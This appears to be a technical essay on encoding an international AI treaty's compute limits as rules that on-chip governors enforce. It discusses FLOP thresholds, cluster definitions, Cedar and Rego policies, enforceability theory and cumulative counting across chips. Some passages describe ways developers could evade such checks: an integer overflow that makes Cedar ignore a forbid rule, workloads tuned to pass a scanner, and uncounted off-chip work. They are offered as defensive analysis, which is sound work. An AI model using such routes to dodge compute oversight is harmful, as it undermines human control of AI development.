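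Even a precise numerical limit can leave a gap. The draft requires approval for runs "above" the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP but not for runs of "less" than that, so it doesn't cover a run of exactly 10^22 FLOP. Such a run is unlikely, but a program has to either require approval for it or not, and requiring approval is safer.

The governor also needs a large enough counter. A common 64-bit counter can hold about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 at half speed would pass in a little over ten hours. If the governor counts in units of a trillion operations, the main limit becomes 10^12 units and fits easily. It should carry any remainder into the next reading so that rounding errors do not add up.

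Timing matters more, because the draft requires approval before a run starts, when the final count does not yet exist. The governor therefore has to use the developer's estimate. If the estimate is too low, the governor can halt the run when the real count reaches the threshold. The draft supports this, since a state that discovers a run above the limits must stop it and may resume it only with the technical body's approval.

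### The rule as pseudocode

With those choices made, the clause is short. This version applies the post-training limit to every model, as Article IV does.

```
STRICT        = 10^24 FLOP
POST_TRAINING = 10^23 FLOP
MONITORED     = 10^22 FLOP

before a run starts, and after every new count:

    size  = larger of (declared total, operations so far)
    limit = STRICT

    if nobody has proved that the starting parameters are untrained:
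        limit = POST_TRAINING

    if a valid signed exemption names this run:
        limit = the limit in the exemption

    if a signed order to pause this run is in force:
        halt
    if size > limit:
        halt
    if size >= MONITORED and (either inspector's signature is missing
                              or the code is not the code they approved):
        halt
    otherwise:
        continue
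```

The model with 3.8 billion parameters, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, falls below the ban but needs both signatures. The European Commission lists eight models of this general size, the smallest with 600 million parameters, and all eight fall between the draft's monitored and strict thresholds. The inspectors would therefore spend much of their time on models far smaller than frontier models.

A developer who declares 9 × 10^21 FLOP can start without a signature, but the run halts if it reaches 10^22. A developer who wants to add 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training to a model released in 2025 cannot start at all.

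The pseudocode also has a bug in how it handles restarts. Large training runs often crash, and engineers restart them from a saved copy of the model. Because the saved parameters are already trained, the rule would treat the restart as post-training and cut the limit to a tenth. To fix this, the governor has to treat the restart as part of the original run and carry over both its count and its approval. Lawyers reading Article IV might not notice the bug, because they would assume an interrupted run is still one run. Whether separate runs on the same model should also add up is a broader question about cumulative rules.

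### When chips form a cluster

Article V requires owners to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility. This limit supports the others because a developer with only a few unmonitored chips would need years to complete a banned run.

A cluster is covered if its combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The draft sets the speed limit at 253,184 units of total processing performance, the measure used in American export controls, and the memory limit at 1,280 GB. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are physically together, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

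The first part of the test is simple arithmetic. For four chips, using their speed on 16-bit numbers, the largest clusters that would escape each limit are:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Most chips under the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 15 | 9 |
| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 12 | 5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 7 | 4 |

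For the newer chips, memory is the tighter limit, so the phrase "16 H100-equivalents" overstates how many of them an owner could keep outside a declared facility. Rounding can also affect whether a cluster complies. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, but if a programmer enters that speed as 989.5 trillion operations a second instead of 989, a cluster of sixteen exceeds the speed limit by 0.05%.

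The second part of the test is harder. The draft gives three eight-chip servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster. If three unrelated companies each rent one of those servers, the example still seems to apply, although none can use the others' chips. A governor cannot directly detect which building it is in. It would need a trusted location record, and somebody would have to decide whether two buildings on one campus count as one.

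The bandwidth limit could refer to the cables' capacity or to the traffic they actually carry. The total bandwidth also depends on the number of connections. Two servers linked at 10 gigabits a second are under the limit, but three servers all linked to one another at that speed are over it, because their three connections add up to 30 gigabits a second.

The phrase "networked to perform workloads together" is meant to cover chips at distant sites that cooperate over slower links. The governor could use the developer's declaration of which chips will exchange data and treat every chip on the list as part of one cluster. This would work if the developer was honest, but it might miss a developer who ran two supposedly separate jobs and copied the parameters between them once a day. It would also include two sites that share the work of answering users' questions, even if neither is training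 anything.

The definition also has a drafting slip. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, which, read literally, includes seventeen H100s belonging to seventeen strangers. A sensible reader would not take it that way, because Article V lets people keep small numbers of chips. But a program that followed the literal words would treat almost every AI chip in the world as part of a covered cluster.

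### How far apart the proposed limits are

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set no thresholds because they focus on verification methods. The four that do are the model draft, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), and Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

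| Limit | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban (FLOP) | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Post-training ban (FLOP) | 10^23 | – | – | – |
| Training needs a licence or monitoring (FLOP) | 10^22 | – | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Ban on cluster speed (FLOP/s) | – | – | 10^19 | 10^20 |
| Cluster needs a licence or monitoring (FLOP/s) | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 | – | 10^17 | 10^18 |

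The compute limits above which training is banned differ by a factor of a thousand. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal under the model draft but would fall below even the licensing threshold in the plans of Miotti and colleagues and of Aguirre.

Much of the difference comes from how early each plan tries to stop. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the frontier of August 2025 because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. By their count, 50 to 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. They also propose banning much AI research, because they expect any fixed limit to weaken without such a ban.

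The speed limits make two apparently identical bans quite different. About 10,000 H100s running at peak speed reach the 10^19 FLOP/s cap set by Miotti and colleagues, and a cluster running at that cap would take more than three years to perform 10^27 operations. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, so the largest legal cluster could reach the same total in 116 days. A governor could enforce a speed cap without information about a job's purpose or history, as long as it could identify the chips in the cluster.

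The source is unclear about what should happen when a run crosses one of these numbers. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a possible "initial ceiling" but also write that crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban, which is probably the intended meaning, since Koopmanschap worked on both papers. A programmer would still have to ask which is meant, because a ban means halting the run and scrutiny may mean only sending a report.

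### Words that need a person

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this kind of uncertainty open texture. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric car. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that better drafting cannot remove every doubtful case. Lawmakers cannot foresee every situation, and they have not decided how to balance their aims in the ones they did not foresee, so somebody has to make that choice when a new case comes up.

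A programmer has to decide what an ambiguous treaty term means before a case arises. If the programmer defines "physically co-located" as within 100 metres, the program will give an answer for every pair of chips, including pairs that the negotiators would have treated differently. The treaty's wording is still open to interpretation, but the programmer has chosen one reading, perhaps without telling anyone.

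Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that even apparently clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He asked whether the park rule would forbid local patriots from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but banning it may do nothing for the peace of the park. A weather model could pose a similar problem for the training ban. Its training might exceed 10^24 FLOP even though the model is useless for anything the treaty aims to prevent.

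Under the model draft's exemptions, the technical body can approve larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General has "deemed safe". The chip cannot check whether that description is accurate, because the arithmetic does not show what a run is for. But the phrase requires only the Director-General's decision, and a governor can check a signature on that decision.

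The signed exemption would have to specify the run, the new limit and an expiry date. For runs between the monitored and strict thresholds, an exemption can create a "presumption of approval" from the technical body. The draft does not explain whether the American and Chinese inspectors must still sign, so the signed exemption would have to settle that too. If approval is presumed unless somebody objects, the governor also needs a time limit for objections.

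Other phrases have no usable stand-in. Article I forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and Article IV allows the technical body to pause a run that shows "worrisome" abilities. People have to interpret those words, and the governor can only carry out a signed instruction.

Treaties have good reason to keep qualitative terms to a minimum. Scher and colleagues point out that arms control treaties use numerical limits partly to prevent disputes over what qualitative language means. Aguirre recommends defining whatever states prohibit as crisply as possible, and having strong institutions handle the grey areas of what states only manage. This division is sensible, but exemptions bring human judgement back into the prohibitions.

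They also bring in politics, because the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, appoints and can dismiss the Director-General, and either country can veto an exemption. In practice, an activity would count as safe if the Director-General approved it and neither country objected. A governor could verify both conditions without any information about the model.

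Negotiators should also consider the choices that programmers would otherwise make alone. The model draft already marks several places where an annex must supply details, including the definition of an AI chip and the procedure for monitoring runs. It has no such note about how to convert to FP16, how to treat recomputation or what "physically co-located" means, though each could determine whether a run is legal.

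## What can a policy language say, and what can it not?

Engineers could write the Article IV rule directly into the governor's firmware, in an ordinary programming language such as C. Or they could write it in a policy language, a small language for stating who may do what and under which conditions. A program called a policy engine compares each request with the rules and returns "allow" or "deny".

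*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for keeping rules out of the main program. Programmers easily drop a "not" or nest conditions wrongly, an auditor has to read the program's code to find out what it permits, and every rule change requires a new version of the program. These drawbacks would be worse on an AI chip, because the auditor may work for a rival state. With a policy language, the auditor could study the engine that applies the rules once, then read a page or so of rules at each update.

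### One limit in two languages

XACML, an industry standard for access rules, uses XML, a data format that can be hard to read. Two newer languages, Rego and Cedar, are easier to read. Rego is the policy language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. Amazon Web Services developed Cedar and uses it in its cloud products.

Take the model draft's two thresholds for training runs, 10^22 FLOP for approval and 10^24 FLOP for the ban, and leave out post-training and exemptions. In Cedar, with sizes in trillions of FLOP, the rule could look like this:

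```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Train", resource)
when { context.size < 10000000000 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"Train", resource)
when { context.size <= 1000000000000
       && context.usSigned && context.chinaSigned };
```

Neither rule permits a run above 10^24 FLOP, and Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. A policy can also include "forbid" rules, which override every "permit" rule, so a "permit" rule added carelessly later cannot undo a ban.

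Rego has no built-in meaning for "allow" or "deny", so the author has to set the default:

```
package training

default allow := false

total := sum([job.size | some job in input.jobs])

allow if total < 10000000000

allow if {
    total <= 1000000000000
    input.us_signed
    input.china_signed
}
```

The Rego version takes a list of jobs and adds up their sizes itself, using one of several built-in functions for summarising lists in Styra's *rego cheat sheet*. Cedar can add two numbers but cannot total a list of unknown length, so the governor would have to calculate the sum first and pass in the result. As Cutler and colleagues define Cedar, a policy can also multiply a value only by a fixed number, so it cannot contain the export-control formula, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The governor's firmware would have to do that arithmetic, and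 auditors would have to check it there.

Rego is flexible enough that a small mistake can let a banned run through. The square brackets around the job sizes create a list. Curly brackets would create a set, which drops duplicates, so two jobs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP each would count as one and stay under the ban's threshold. A job with no recorded size would drop out of the list and add nothing to the total. Open Policy Agent's *policy language* reference shows how to supply a default for a missing value, and a cautious author would choose one large enough to block the run.

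According to Cedar's documentation, its whole numbers stop at about 9.2 × 10^18, which is why the example counts in trillions. A calculation that exceeds this range causes an error, and Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. Suppose a "forbid" rule adds the operations a developer plans for two stages of training and blocks the run if the sum is too large. If the developer enters the largest possible number for both stages, the sum overflows and Cedar ignores the rule. The run then goes ahead if any other rule permits it. Making the limit a condition of the permission, as in the example above, is safer because an error there leaves the run without permission.

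### Why Cedar has no general loops

Cedar's designers left out general loops on purpose. A Cedar policy reads a limited number of values and always finishes, so a tool can translate the whole policy into a logical formula. To compare two policies, the tool builds a formula that is true for any request that one policy allows and the other denies. It then runs a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. If none exist, the two policies agree on every request. Otherwise, the solver produces a request on which they differ.

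Cutler and colleagues demonstrate this on a to-do list app. A rewritten rule was supposed to keep stopping interns from creating lists, but the solver found that it also stopped them from seeing lists they already owned. Translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average across their test applications. A state that received a proposed treaty update could use the same method to look for any run that the new policy would allow but the old one would forbid.

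No tool can determine for every pair of Rego policies whether the two are equivalent. Rego builds on an older language, Datalog, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for arbitrary Datalog programs. Auditors could still compare policies as short as the one above, but the method might not work on the next update.

Speed matters less, because a governor that checks a run once a second could tolerate either language, though Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego in tests by Cutler and colleagues at Amazon. Rego's worst case is more of a concern, because its running time can grow exponentially and a developer would control some of the input. For a rule that rival states have to approve, Cedar's restrictions seem worth the extra arithmetic in firmware. Cedar's makers have also proved properties of the language itself, which is relevant to how states could audit the code.

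### Rules about order and time

Cedar and Rego decide each request from the facts supplied with it, but many treaty duties concern sequence and timing, such as reporting before training, pausing after an order, or testing within a month. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for such rules, adds terms like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Some versions can also express time limits.

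Some rules that are easy to write in temporal logic are impossible to enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives examples of an enforceable rule and an unenforceable one. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by refusing logins until that time has passed. The second requires a system to deliver something within three time units of a request. A monitor can halt the system before the deadline, but it can't stop time from passing, so the rule is still broken if nothing has been delivered.

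A governor controls whether the chip runs but can only observe the time. It could therefore enforce "no training for 72 hours after a pause order", but not "test every new model within 30 days of training". It would only detect a breach of that duty. Drafters could replace the duty with a ban the governor could enforce, such as "no use of a model after day 30 without a signed test result". Nobody would have to run the test, but an untested model could not run on governed chips after day 30.

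For some formal languages, Basin and colleagues give algorithms that determine whether a rule is enforceable and, if it is, generate a monitor for it. They also prove that no such algorithm exists for certain more expressive languages. Negotiators who chose a language with such an algorithm could check whether a rule is enforceable before agreeing on its wording.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

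The theory behind these examples starts with Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), who asked what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt it. Any such rule must meet three conditions:

- It judges each execution of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible executions.
- Once an execution has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair the breach.
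- Every breach shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, a term unrelated to AI safety. A safety property requires that some specified bad thing never happens. A cap of 10^24 FLOP on a run qualifies because the count depends only on what the run has done, never falls, and passes the cap at a specific operation. The monitor can store a record of earlier steps, so caps on longer-term totals also qualify in principle, though keeping a total across many chips brings its own problems. Some safety properties are unenforceable. A delivery deadline is one example, because the monitor cannot stop time from passing.

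A monitor cannot enforce a ban on leaking information by watching a single execution. Suppose a treaty required that a program's output reveal nothing about a secret dataset. Whether the output complies depends on what it would have been with different data, which a monitor cannot see from one execution. The monitor could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send any message after it has read a file, but this would also block harmless messages.

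A monitor that can only block actions also cannot enforce a promise to act. Schneider imagines one that, once a customer has paid, stops the seller from doing anything except deliver. The seller can comply by doing nothing. Similarly, a treaty might require a state to share its safety research, but halting the state's chips would not produce any reports.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The monitor must still ensure that all visible behaviour obeys the rule, and it must not change the meaning of behaviour that already obeyed the rule.

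A governor could use such powers to let a training run finish but hold back the model's parameters until a valid evaluation arrived. Outsiders would then never receive an unevaluated model, though one would exist inside the data centre until then. The governor could supply the missing evaluation itself only if it could run the test.

### What nobody can decide in advance

A governor cannot reliably decide, before an arbitrary program runs, whether it will obey the treaty. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This result is now known as Rice's theorem.

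No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever train a model. If one could, it would also solve a problem known to be unsolvable. Given any program X that does no training, one could write a new program that runs X and starts training only if X finishes. Checking whether the new program ever trains a model would then determine whether X ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do for every program.

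Fixed numerical limits are different because a checker can, in principle, decide whether a program obeys them. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), point out that one can tell whether a program stops within 100 steps by simulating 100 steps. The same method would work for a limit of 10^24 operations, but the checker might have to perform all of them, which is as much computation as the largest legal run. A checker that used less computation could accept only the programs it verified as compliant, but it would then reject some legal ones.

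A monitor avoids the problem by intervening only when a forbidden step is about to happen, so it does not have to predict the whole run. Hamlen and colleagues prove that if monitors and advance checks have the same information, monitors can enforce every rule that advance checks can, and some others.

Recorded computations have the same advantage. A program may contain branches that depend on data nobody has seen yet, but Petrie and Aarne note that a log needs to include only the operations that took place. The log is a finite list, so a computer can always finish counting it. But a breach may not be discovered until months into a run, after the developer has paid for most of the computation.

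Even a complete log is not enough to determine whether the finished model would help someone build a weapon, because that depends on how the model responds to prompts nobody has tried.

### Where a rule gets its facts

In both code examples, the policy engine receives the size of a job as a number and cannot check it. Schneider raises a similar problem with the rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. Likewise, a rule about training needs a governor that recognises every way of changing a model's parameters.

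Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to get facts about a workload. The simplest to build is a log for human auditors. The governor takes snapshots of the chip's memory at random times and securely stores a short fingerprint of each. Later, the developer gives auditors the full snapshots, which must match the fingerprints, along with the code and data that show how each snapshot led to the next. Auditors can learn a great deal from these records, but they also see the developer's secrets, and the work takes skilled engineers a lot of time. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors might open the logs only after an incident, or after a delay that makes the secrets less valuable.

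Automated scanning can work without changes to the developer's software. The governor measures things like power use, memory use and traffic between chips, and infers the type of workload, such as reinforcement learning. It will sometimes flag permitted work and sometimes miss banned work. A developer with a copy of the scanner can keep adjusting a banned workload until it passes, and a treaty that requires open code gives every developer a copy. Inspectors could make secret cheating riskier by running an improved scanner over old logs.

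A developer could also declare a workload's compute graph, which lists the mathematical operations and the data that passes between them. If the developer declares the whole graph, the governor can check it before any work begins. Rice's theorem does not prevent this check, because the graph is a fixed list of operations and not an arbitrary program. But a fixed graph cannot describe a mixture-of-experts model, in which the data determine which parts of the model process each token. Many of the largest models work this way.

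For those models, the developer's software can declare each operation as it happens, while the governor recomputes random samples to catch false declarations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip runs ten kernels (batches of operations) a second and that each kernel takes a kilobyte to describe, so 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of data every second. Ten kernels a second looks low because many kernels finish within a millisecond, so the real volume could be far larger. A rule about how a model is built might need much more of the graph than a rule about total FLOP, which needs only a running count from each chip.

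Petrie and Aarne think declaring operations as they happen deserves the most ambitious research. When they wrote in April 2025, this approach still lacked a suitable language for describing the operations. They estimated that developing the language and its checks would take about 20 person-years, and that building tools to translate existing software into it would take about four more. The policy language is therefore the easier part, and Cedar can already compare a number with a limit. But Cedar cannot test whether an operation changed a model's parameters until it receives reliable information about this.

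The remaining option is to let developers use the chip only through an approved programming framework. If the framework provides no way to perform some operation, the governor does not have to detect it. The framework can also require developers to enter a model's size before training starts. This applies Cedar's approach to the workload itself, limiting what developers can write so that others can check it. Developers would have to change how they write software, and adapting an existing framework such as PyTorch could introduce security flaws because it was not built to resist attack.

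### Which aims can become rules

Treaty aims differ in how much of their meaning survives as a rule that a governor can check.

| Aim | Rule a governor could check | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap training runs | The operation count is within the limit | Work on chips without governors |
| Keep clusters small | The chips exchanging data are within the limit | Separate clusters whose owners copy results by hand |
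| Ban a training method | The scanner or framework finds no sign of it | A disguised version of the method |
| Release only tested models | An approved evaluator signed a result for this model | Dangers that the test does not cover |
| Ensure prompt reports | Work stops when a scheduled report is overdue | False or incomplete reports |
| Prevent attacks | An approved misuse filter is running | A harmful request that passes the filter |

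Limits on counts and cluster sizes suit a policy language best, because a governor can observe these quantities and act on them. Choosing the threshold still takes judgement. Aarne and Petrie discuss the related question of which chips an agreement should cover, and think technical thresholds are always imperfect but feasible.

Evaluation results are harder to encode because they come from outside the chip. An evaluator could sign a statement that contains the model's fingerprint, the name of the test and the score. The policy would check the signature, match the fingerprint to the model on the chip and compare the score with a limit. Any further training would change the fingerprint, so the developer could not reuse an old result for a new version. The rule would still depend on the quality of the test and the evaluator.

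No policy language can capture a user's purpose or malice. Hamlen and colleagues explain that a mechanism may fail to enforce a rule because it lacks the computing power to work out the answer from what it observes, or because it cannot observe the relevant events. Detecting a disguised training run may be a problem of computing power, which a better scanner could solve. But when a user searches for software vulnerabilities, their intent leaves no trace on the chip, so neither a better scanner nor a richer language would detect it.

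Aarne and Petrie expect enforcement on the chip to block only some forms of malicious use. They also see verification as an indirect way to keep chips from people who would misuse them. A treaty could ban attacks and leave investigators to judge intent, while the governor enforced a narrower rule, such as refusing to run a powerful model without an approved misuse filter.

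## How can a rule limit a total over time and across many chips?

A policy engine can instantly compare a training run's size with 10^24 FLOP, but the governors must first calculate that size. The run may have lasted several months and used thousands of chips, some of which have since failed. A rule that depends on such a total is called cumulative, while a stateless rule depends only on present facts, such as how many chips are exchanging data.

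### Caps on speed and caps on totals

The main stateless option is to limit the size of a cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) outlines two ways to do this. In a fixed set, the chips in a pod have fast links to one another but only slow links to anything outside the pod. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identities of the chips it communicates with and connects to no more than a set number, which only an authorised body can change.

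Either version is fairly easy to audit, since an inspector can connect one chip too many and see whether the system blocks it. Either also still works after a power cut, because the governor can check the connections again. Petrie and colleagues suggest a maximum cluster size for the baseline policy, the restrictive policy a chip could fall back to if its current policy expired. Simplicity matters there because nobody could reliably fix a bug in a baseline policy later.

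But a cap on speed doesn't limit the total unless something also limits the time. At half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP a day and would reach the model draft's 10^24 FLOP ban in a little over three weeks. A governor that checked only the size of the cluster wouldn't detect this, because the size stays the same as the total grows.

The model draft by Scher and colleagues therefore uses both kinds of rule. Outside declared facilities, its cap of 16 H100s makes a banned run impractically slow. A declared facility may have enough chips to reach the banned total in days, so only a cumulative rule can match the limit there.

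### Rules that change their own inputs

Traditional access control checks a rule only when someone requests access. Park and Sandhu proposed a more general approach, called usage control, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004). The system can keep checking during use, and the use itself can change the facts on which the rule depends. They call such facts mutable attributes. A prepaid balance is one, because it falls as the customer spends it. An immutable attribute changes only when an administrator changes it.

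The timing of the checks and updates depends on the rule. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, a member of a music library pays a dollar for each hour of listening. The library can check her membership before a track starts and add the time to her bill after it ends. If she paid in advance instead, the library would have to reduce her credit during the track, or she could listen for longer than she had paid for.

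A training cap works like the prepaid credit in that the governor has to keep updating the count during the run. The interval between checks determines how far a run can overshoot the cap. In an hour, 10,000 H100s at half speed perform 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so with hourly checks a run could go from nothing to nearly twice the model draft's approval threshold before a governor detected it. Checking every second would reduce the possible overshoot to about 5 × 10^18 FLOP.

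Usage control also covers obligations, which the user must fulfil before or during use, and conditions, such as the time or place. Reporting a run in advance would be an obligation, and keeping a chip in a declared facility would be a condition.

Cedar only returns a decision, so the governor's firmware would also have to update the total. *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, by Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, uses temporal logic to express usage control as sequences of system states. Drafters can use this approach to specify the updates as precisely as the limit.

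Park and Sandhu point out that a system with mutable attributes needs a trusted way to change them, but they leave the method to engineers. On AI chips, the method has to work across a cluster and survive power cuts.

### Counting across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne sketch a way for governors to keep the total together, without a central computer:

1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
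2. The chip's governor creates a new session ID and sets the count for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the governor puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every session that could have contributed, with a count for each.
4. The receiving governor adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, the governor keeps the higher of the two counts.

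Adding up the counts in the log gives the total. Keeping the higher count is safe because a session's count never falls, so the higher count already includes the operations in the lower one.

Petrie and Aarne use an example to explain why each governor needs a separate count for every session. Chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

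| Event | One running total | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A's total is 2,000 | A 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 FLOP | B's total is 3,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A's total is 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 |

The true total is 3,000, but the running total counts A's work twice. If the chips kept passing the data back and forth without doing any more work, each adding the incoming total to its own, the running total would pass 10^24 within another 100 messages. Chips in a real training run may exchange data many thousands of times.

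Separate counts take more space, but not an unreasonable amount. Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for each session ID and 12 bytes for its count, which makes 28 MB for a million chips. One more bit per entry, to distinguish chips from outside data, adds about 0.1 MB, so the total matches their figure of roughly 30 MB. Twelve bytes can hold a count of up to 7.9 × 10^28, well above any of the proposed limits.

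Petrie and Aarne consider a 30 MB log insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips usually send one another. This is fair for large transfers, since a network card that handles 800 gigabits a second could send the log in about 0.3 milliseconds. But if the chip sends only a megabyte of data, the log is about thirty times the size of the message. They suggest that some governors could summarise the counts for groups of chips. This would help, but the summaries would have to avoid bringing back the double counting.

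A chip may still be calculating when it starts to send a result, which would make the log at the front of the message out of date by the end. To account for this, the governor can add an allowance for further work to its own count and stop the transfer if the chip exceeds that allowance. It also holds back incoming data until the transfer is complete. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error does not build up, because other governors keep only the highest figure and never add earlier ones to it.

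No governor has an up-to-date count for every chip, only the highest count that could have affected the data on its own chip. This makes little difference in a large run. If 10,000 H100s running at half speed exchanged results every ten seconds, they would perform about 5 × 10^19 FLOP between exchanges, or 0.005% of the model draft's ban threshold.

The count includes everything a chip has done since its session began, whether or not the work was useful. If a chip answers users' questions all morning and joins a training run in the afternoon, the morning's work counts towards the run unless the operator restarts the chip first. But if a chip sends nothing to other chips after doing some work, that work never enters their logs. Petrie and Aarne suggest this could happen with failed attempts to generate training examples. The European Commission's rule includes discarded samples, so a governor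 applying it would need an additional record of them.

The log also tracks a model's outputs. If a small model trains on text from a larger one, and both ran on governed chips, the larger model's entire total would be added to the small model's. This is close to what Aguirre's definition requires. The European Commission's rule leaves out the larger model's training, so under that rule the policy would have to specify which sessions the governor should subtract.

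When data leaves the cluster, the governor can attach a signed certificate with the detailed log. The log is useful if somebody later combines two models. Suppose two laboratories start from the same model, which took 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and each adds 5 × 10^22. If they then average their parameters, the combined log gives 6 × 10^23. Without the session IDs, a governor could only add the two totals to get 1.1 × 10^24, which is over the ban's threshold.

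This works only if each governor can count the operations on its own chip. Ansari cites an earlier finding that no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms existed.

### Accounting for data from outside

Most training data comes from outside the cluster, without a log. The governor can't determine how much computation produced it, or distinguish a partly trained model without its certificate from other data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the governor compute a fingerprint of all incoming data and log it with the amount of data. The developer can then account for the data through an audit or a delay.

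An inspector audits the data, perhaps by checking the sources of a random sample, and signs a statement that people produced the data. The fingerprint in the statement has to match the one in the log.

To satisfy a required delay, the developer only has to prove that the data is old enough. An auditor can confirm having seen the fingerprint several months earlier without reading the data. A public blockchain, which keeps a dated record that is very hard to alter, could provide the same proof. A delay limits how quickly anyone could continue an old run under a new count, but it does not make the count more accurate.

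Petrie and Aarne illustrate this with a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run and a delay of three months between runs. They calculate that ten runs, totalling 10^27 FLOP, would take at least 30 months. The delays alone guarantee only 27 months, because ten runs have nine gaps between them. The runs themselves would add the other three months if each took about nine days, which would require around 260,000 H100s at half speed. A developer with fewer of these chips would need longer, so 30 months is a reasonable rough minimum for most developers.

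The delay would also affect ordinary work, since a developer who wanted to train on last week's news or recent user conversations would have to wait three months or let in an auditor. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of data in without the wait or the auditor, as long as the governor kept a running total of them. They think a much shorter delay, perhaps only seconds, could stop separate clusters from working together on one run, and a governor with enough memory could impose this shorter delay itself.

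The log also ends when a model leaves the governed chips, since nobody counts further work done on it using other hardware. Petrie and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that this uncounted work would take a model further past the intended limits than another tenfold increase in computation would. They recommend setting conservative thresholds for the models that developers may take off the governed chips.

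### Keeping a total through a power cut

A model's running total can be stored alongside the model. When a developer saves a partly trained model, the governors can sign its log, and after a restart they can load the model and the log together. If a chip loses power, its governor loses the latest count, but the chip also loses any results it had not yet sent, so the uncounted work never reaches the model.

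The same reasoning applies if the developer abandons a week of training and goes back to an older copy of the model. The log goes back too, and it is correct for that copy. However, the model draft counts the operations "done" in a run, which arguably include those from the abandoned week. Under that reading, a governor would need a record for the run as well as a log for the model.

Other totals belong to a chip or its owner, such as the running total of unexplained data or a computing allowance that the governor reduces as the chip works. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which up to 10,000 small security blocks on a chip enforce such an allowance. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Allowances are also a simpler way to cap a group of chips, because the chips don't need to exchange logs. If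 1,000 chips each receive an allowance of 10^21 FLOP, together they cannot perform more than 10^24. But work that has nothing to do with training would also use up the allowance, and somebody would have to issue new ones.

A chip's record of its remaining allowance has to survive a power cut. But *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains that a secure processor protects a program's data only while the program runs. Once the power is off, someone could replace the stored data with an older version, and the processor would not detect the change. A signature doesn't help, because the older version also has a valid one.

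The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a piece of hardware whose value can only go up. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes how to use one. Each time the governor saved its record, it would raise the counter by one and include the new value in the record. If the counter stood at 412 when the power failed, the governor would accept a record numbered 412 after the restart and reject one numbered 400. The counter numbers the records, not FLOP, so the governor can still correct a total that was too high.

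These counters cannot keep up with constant changes. *CRISP* (2024) reports that the counters in Intel's secure processors were too slow and limited to be practical, and that those in ordinary security chips also wear out fairly soon. It found that a type of protected flash memory lasts much longer and responds faster. A governor would still have to save its record at intervals, and its designers would have to decide how to handle work done between saves.

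*CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for secure virtual machines, can hold back further changes until it has saved the current batch, so that a crash loses at most one batch. It can also let changes continue during the save, which is faster but puts two batches at risk.

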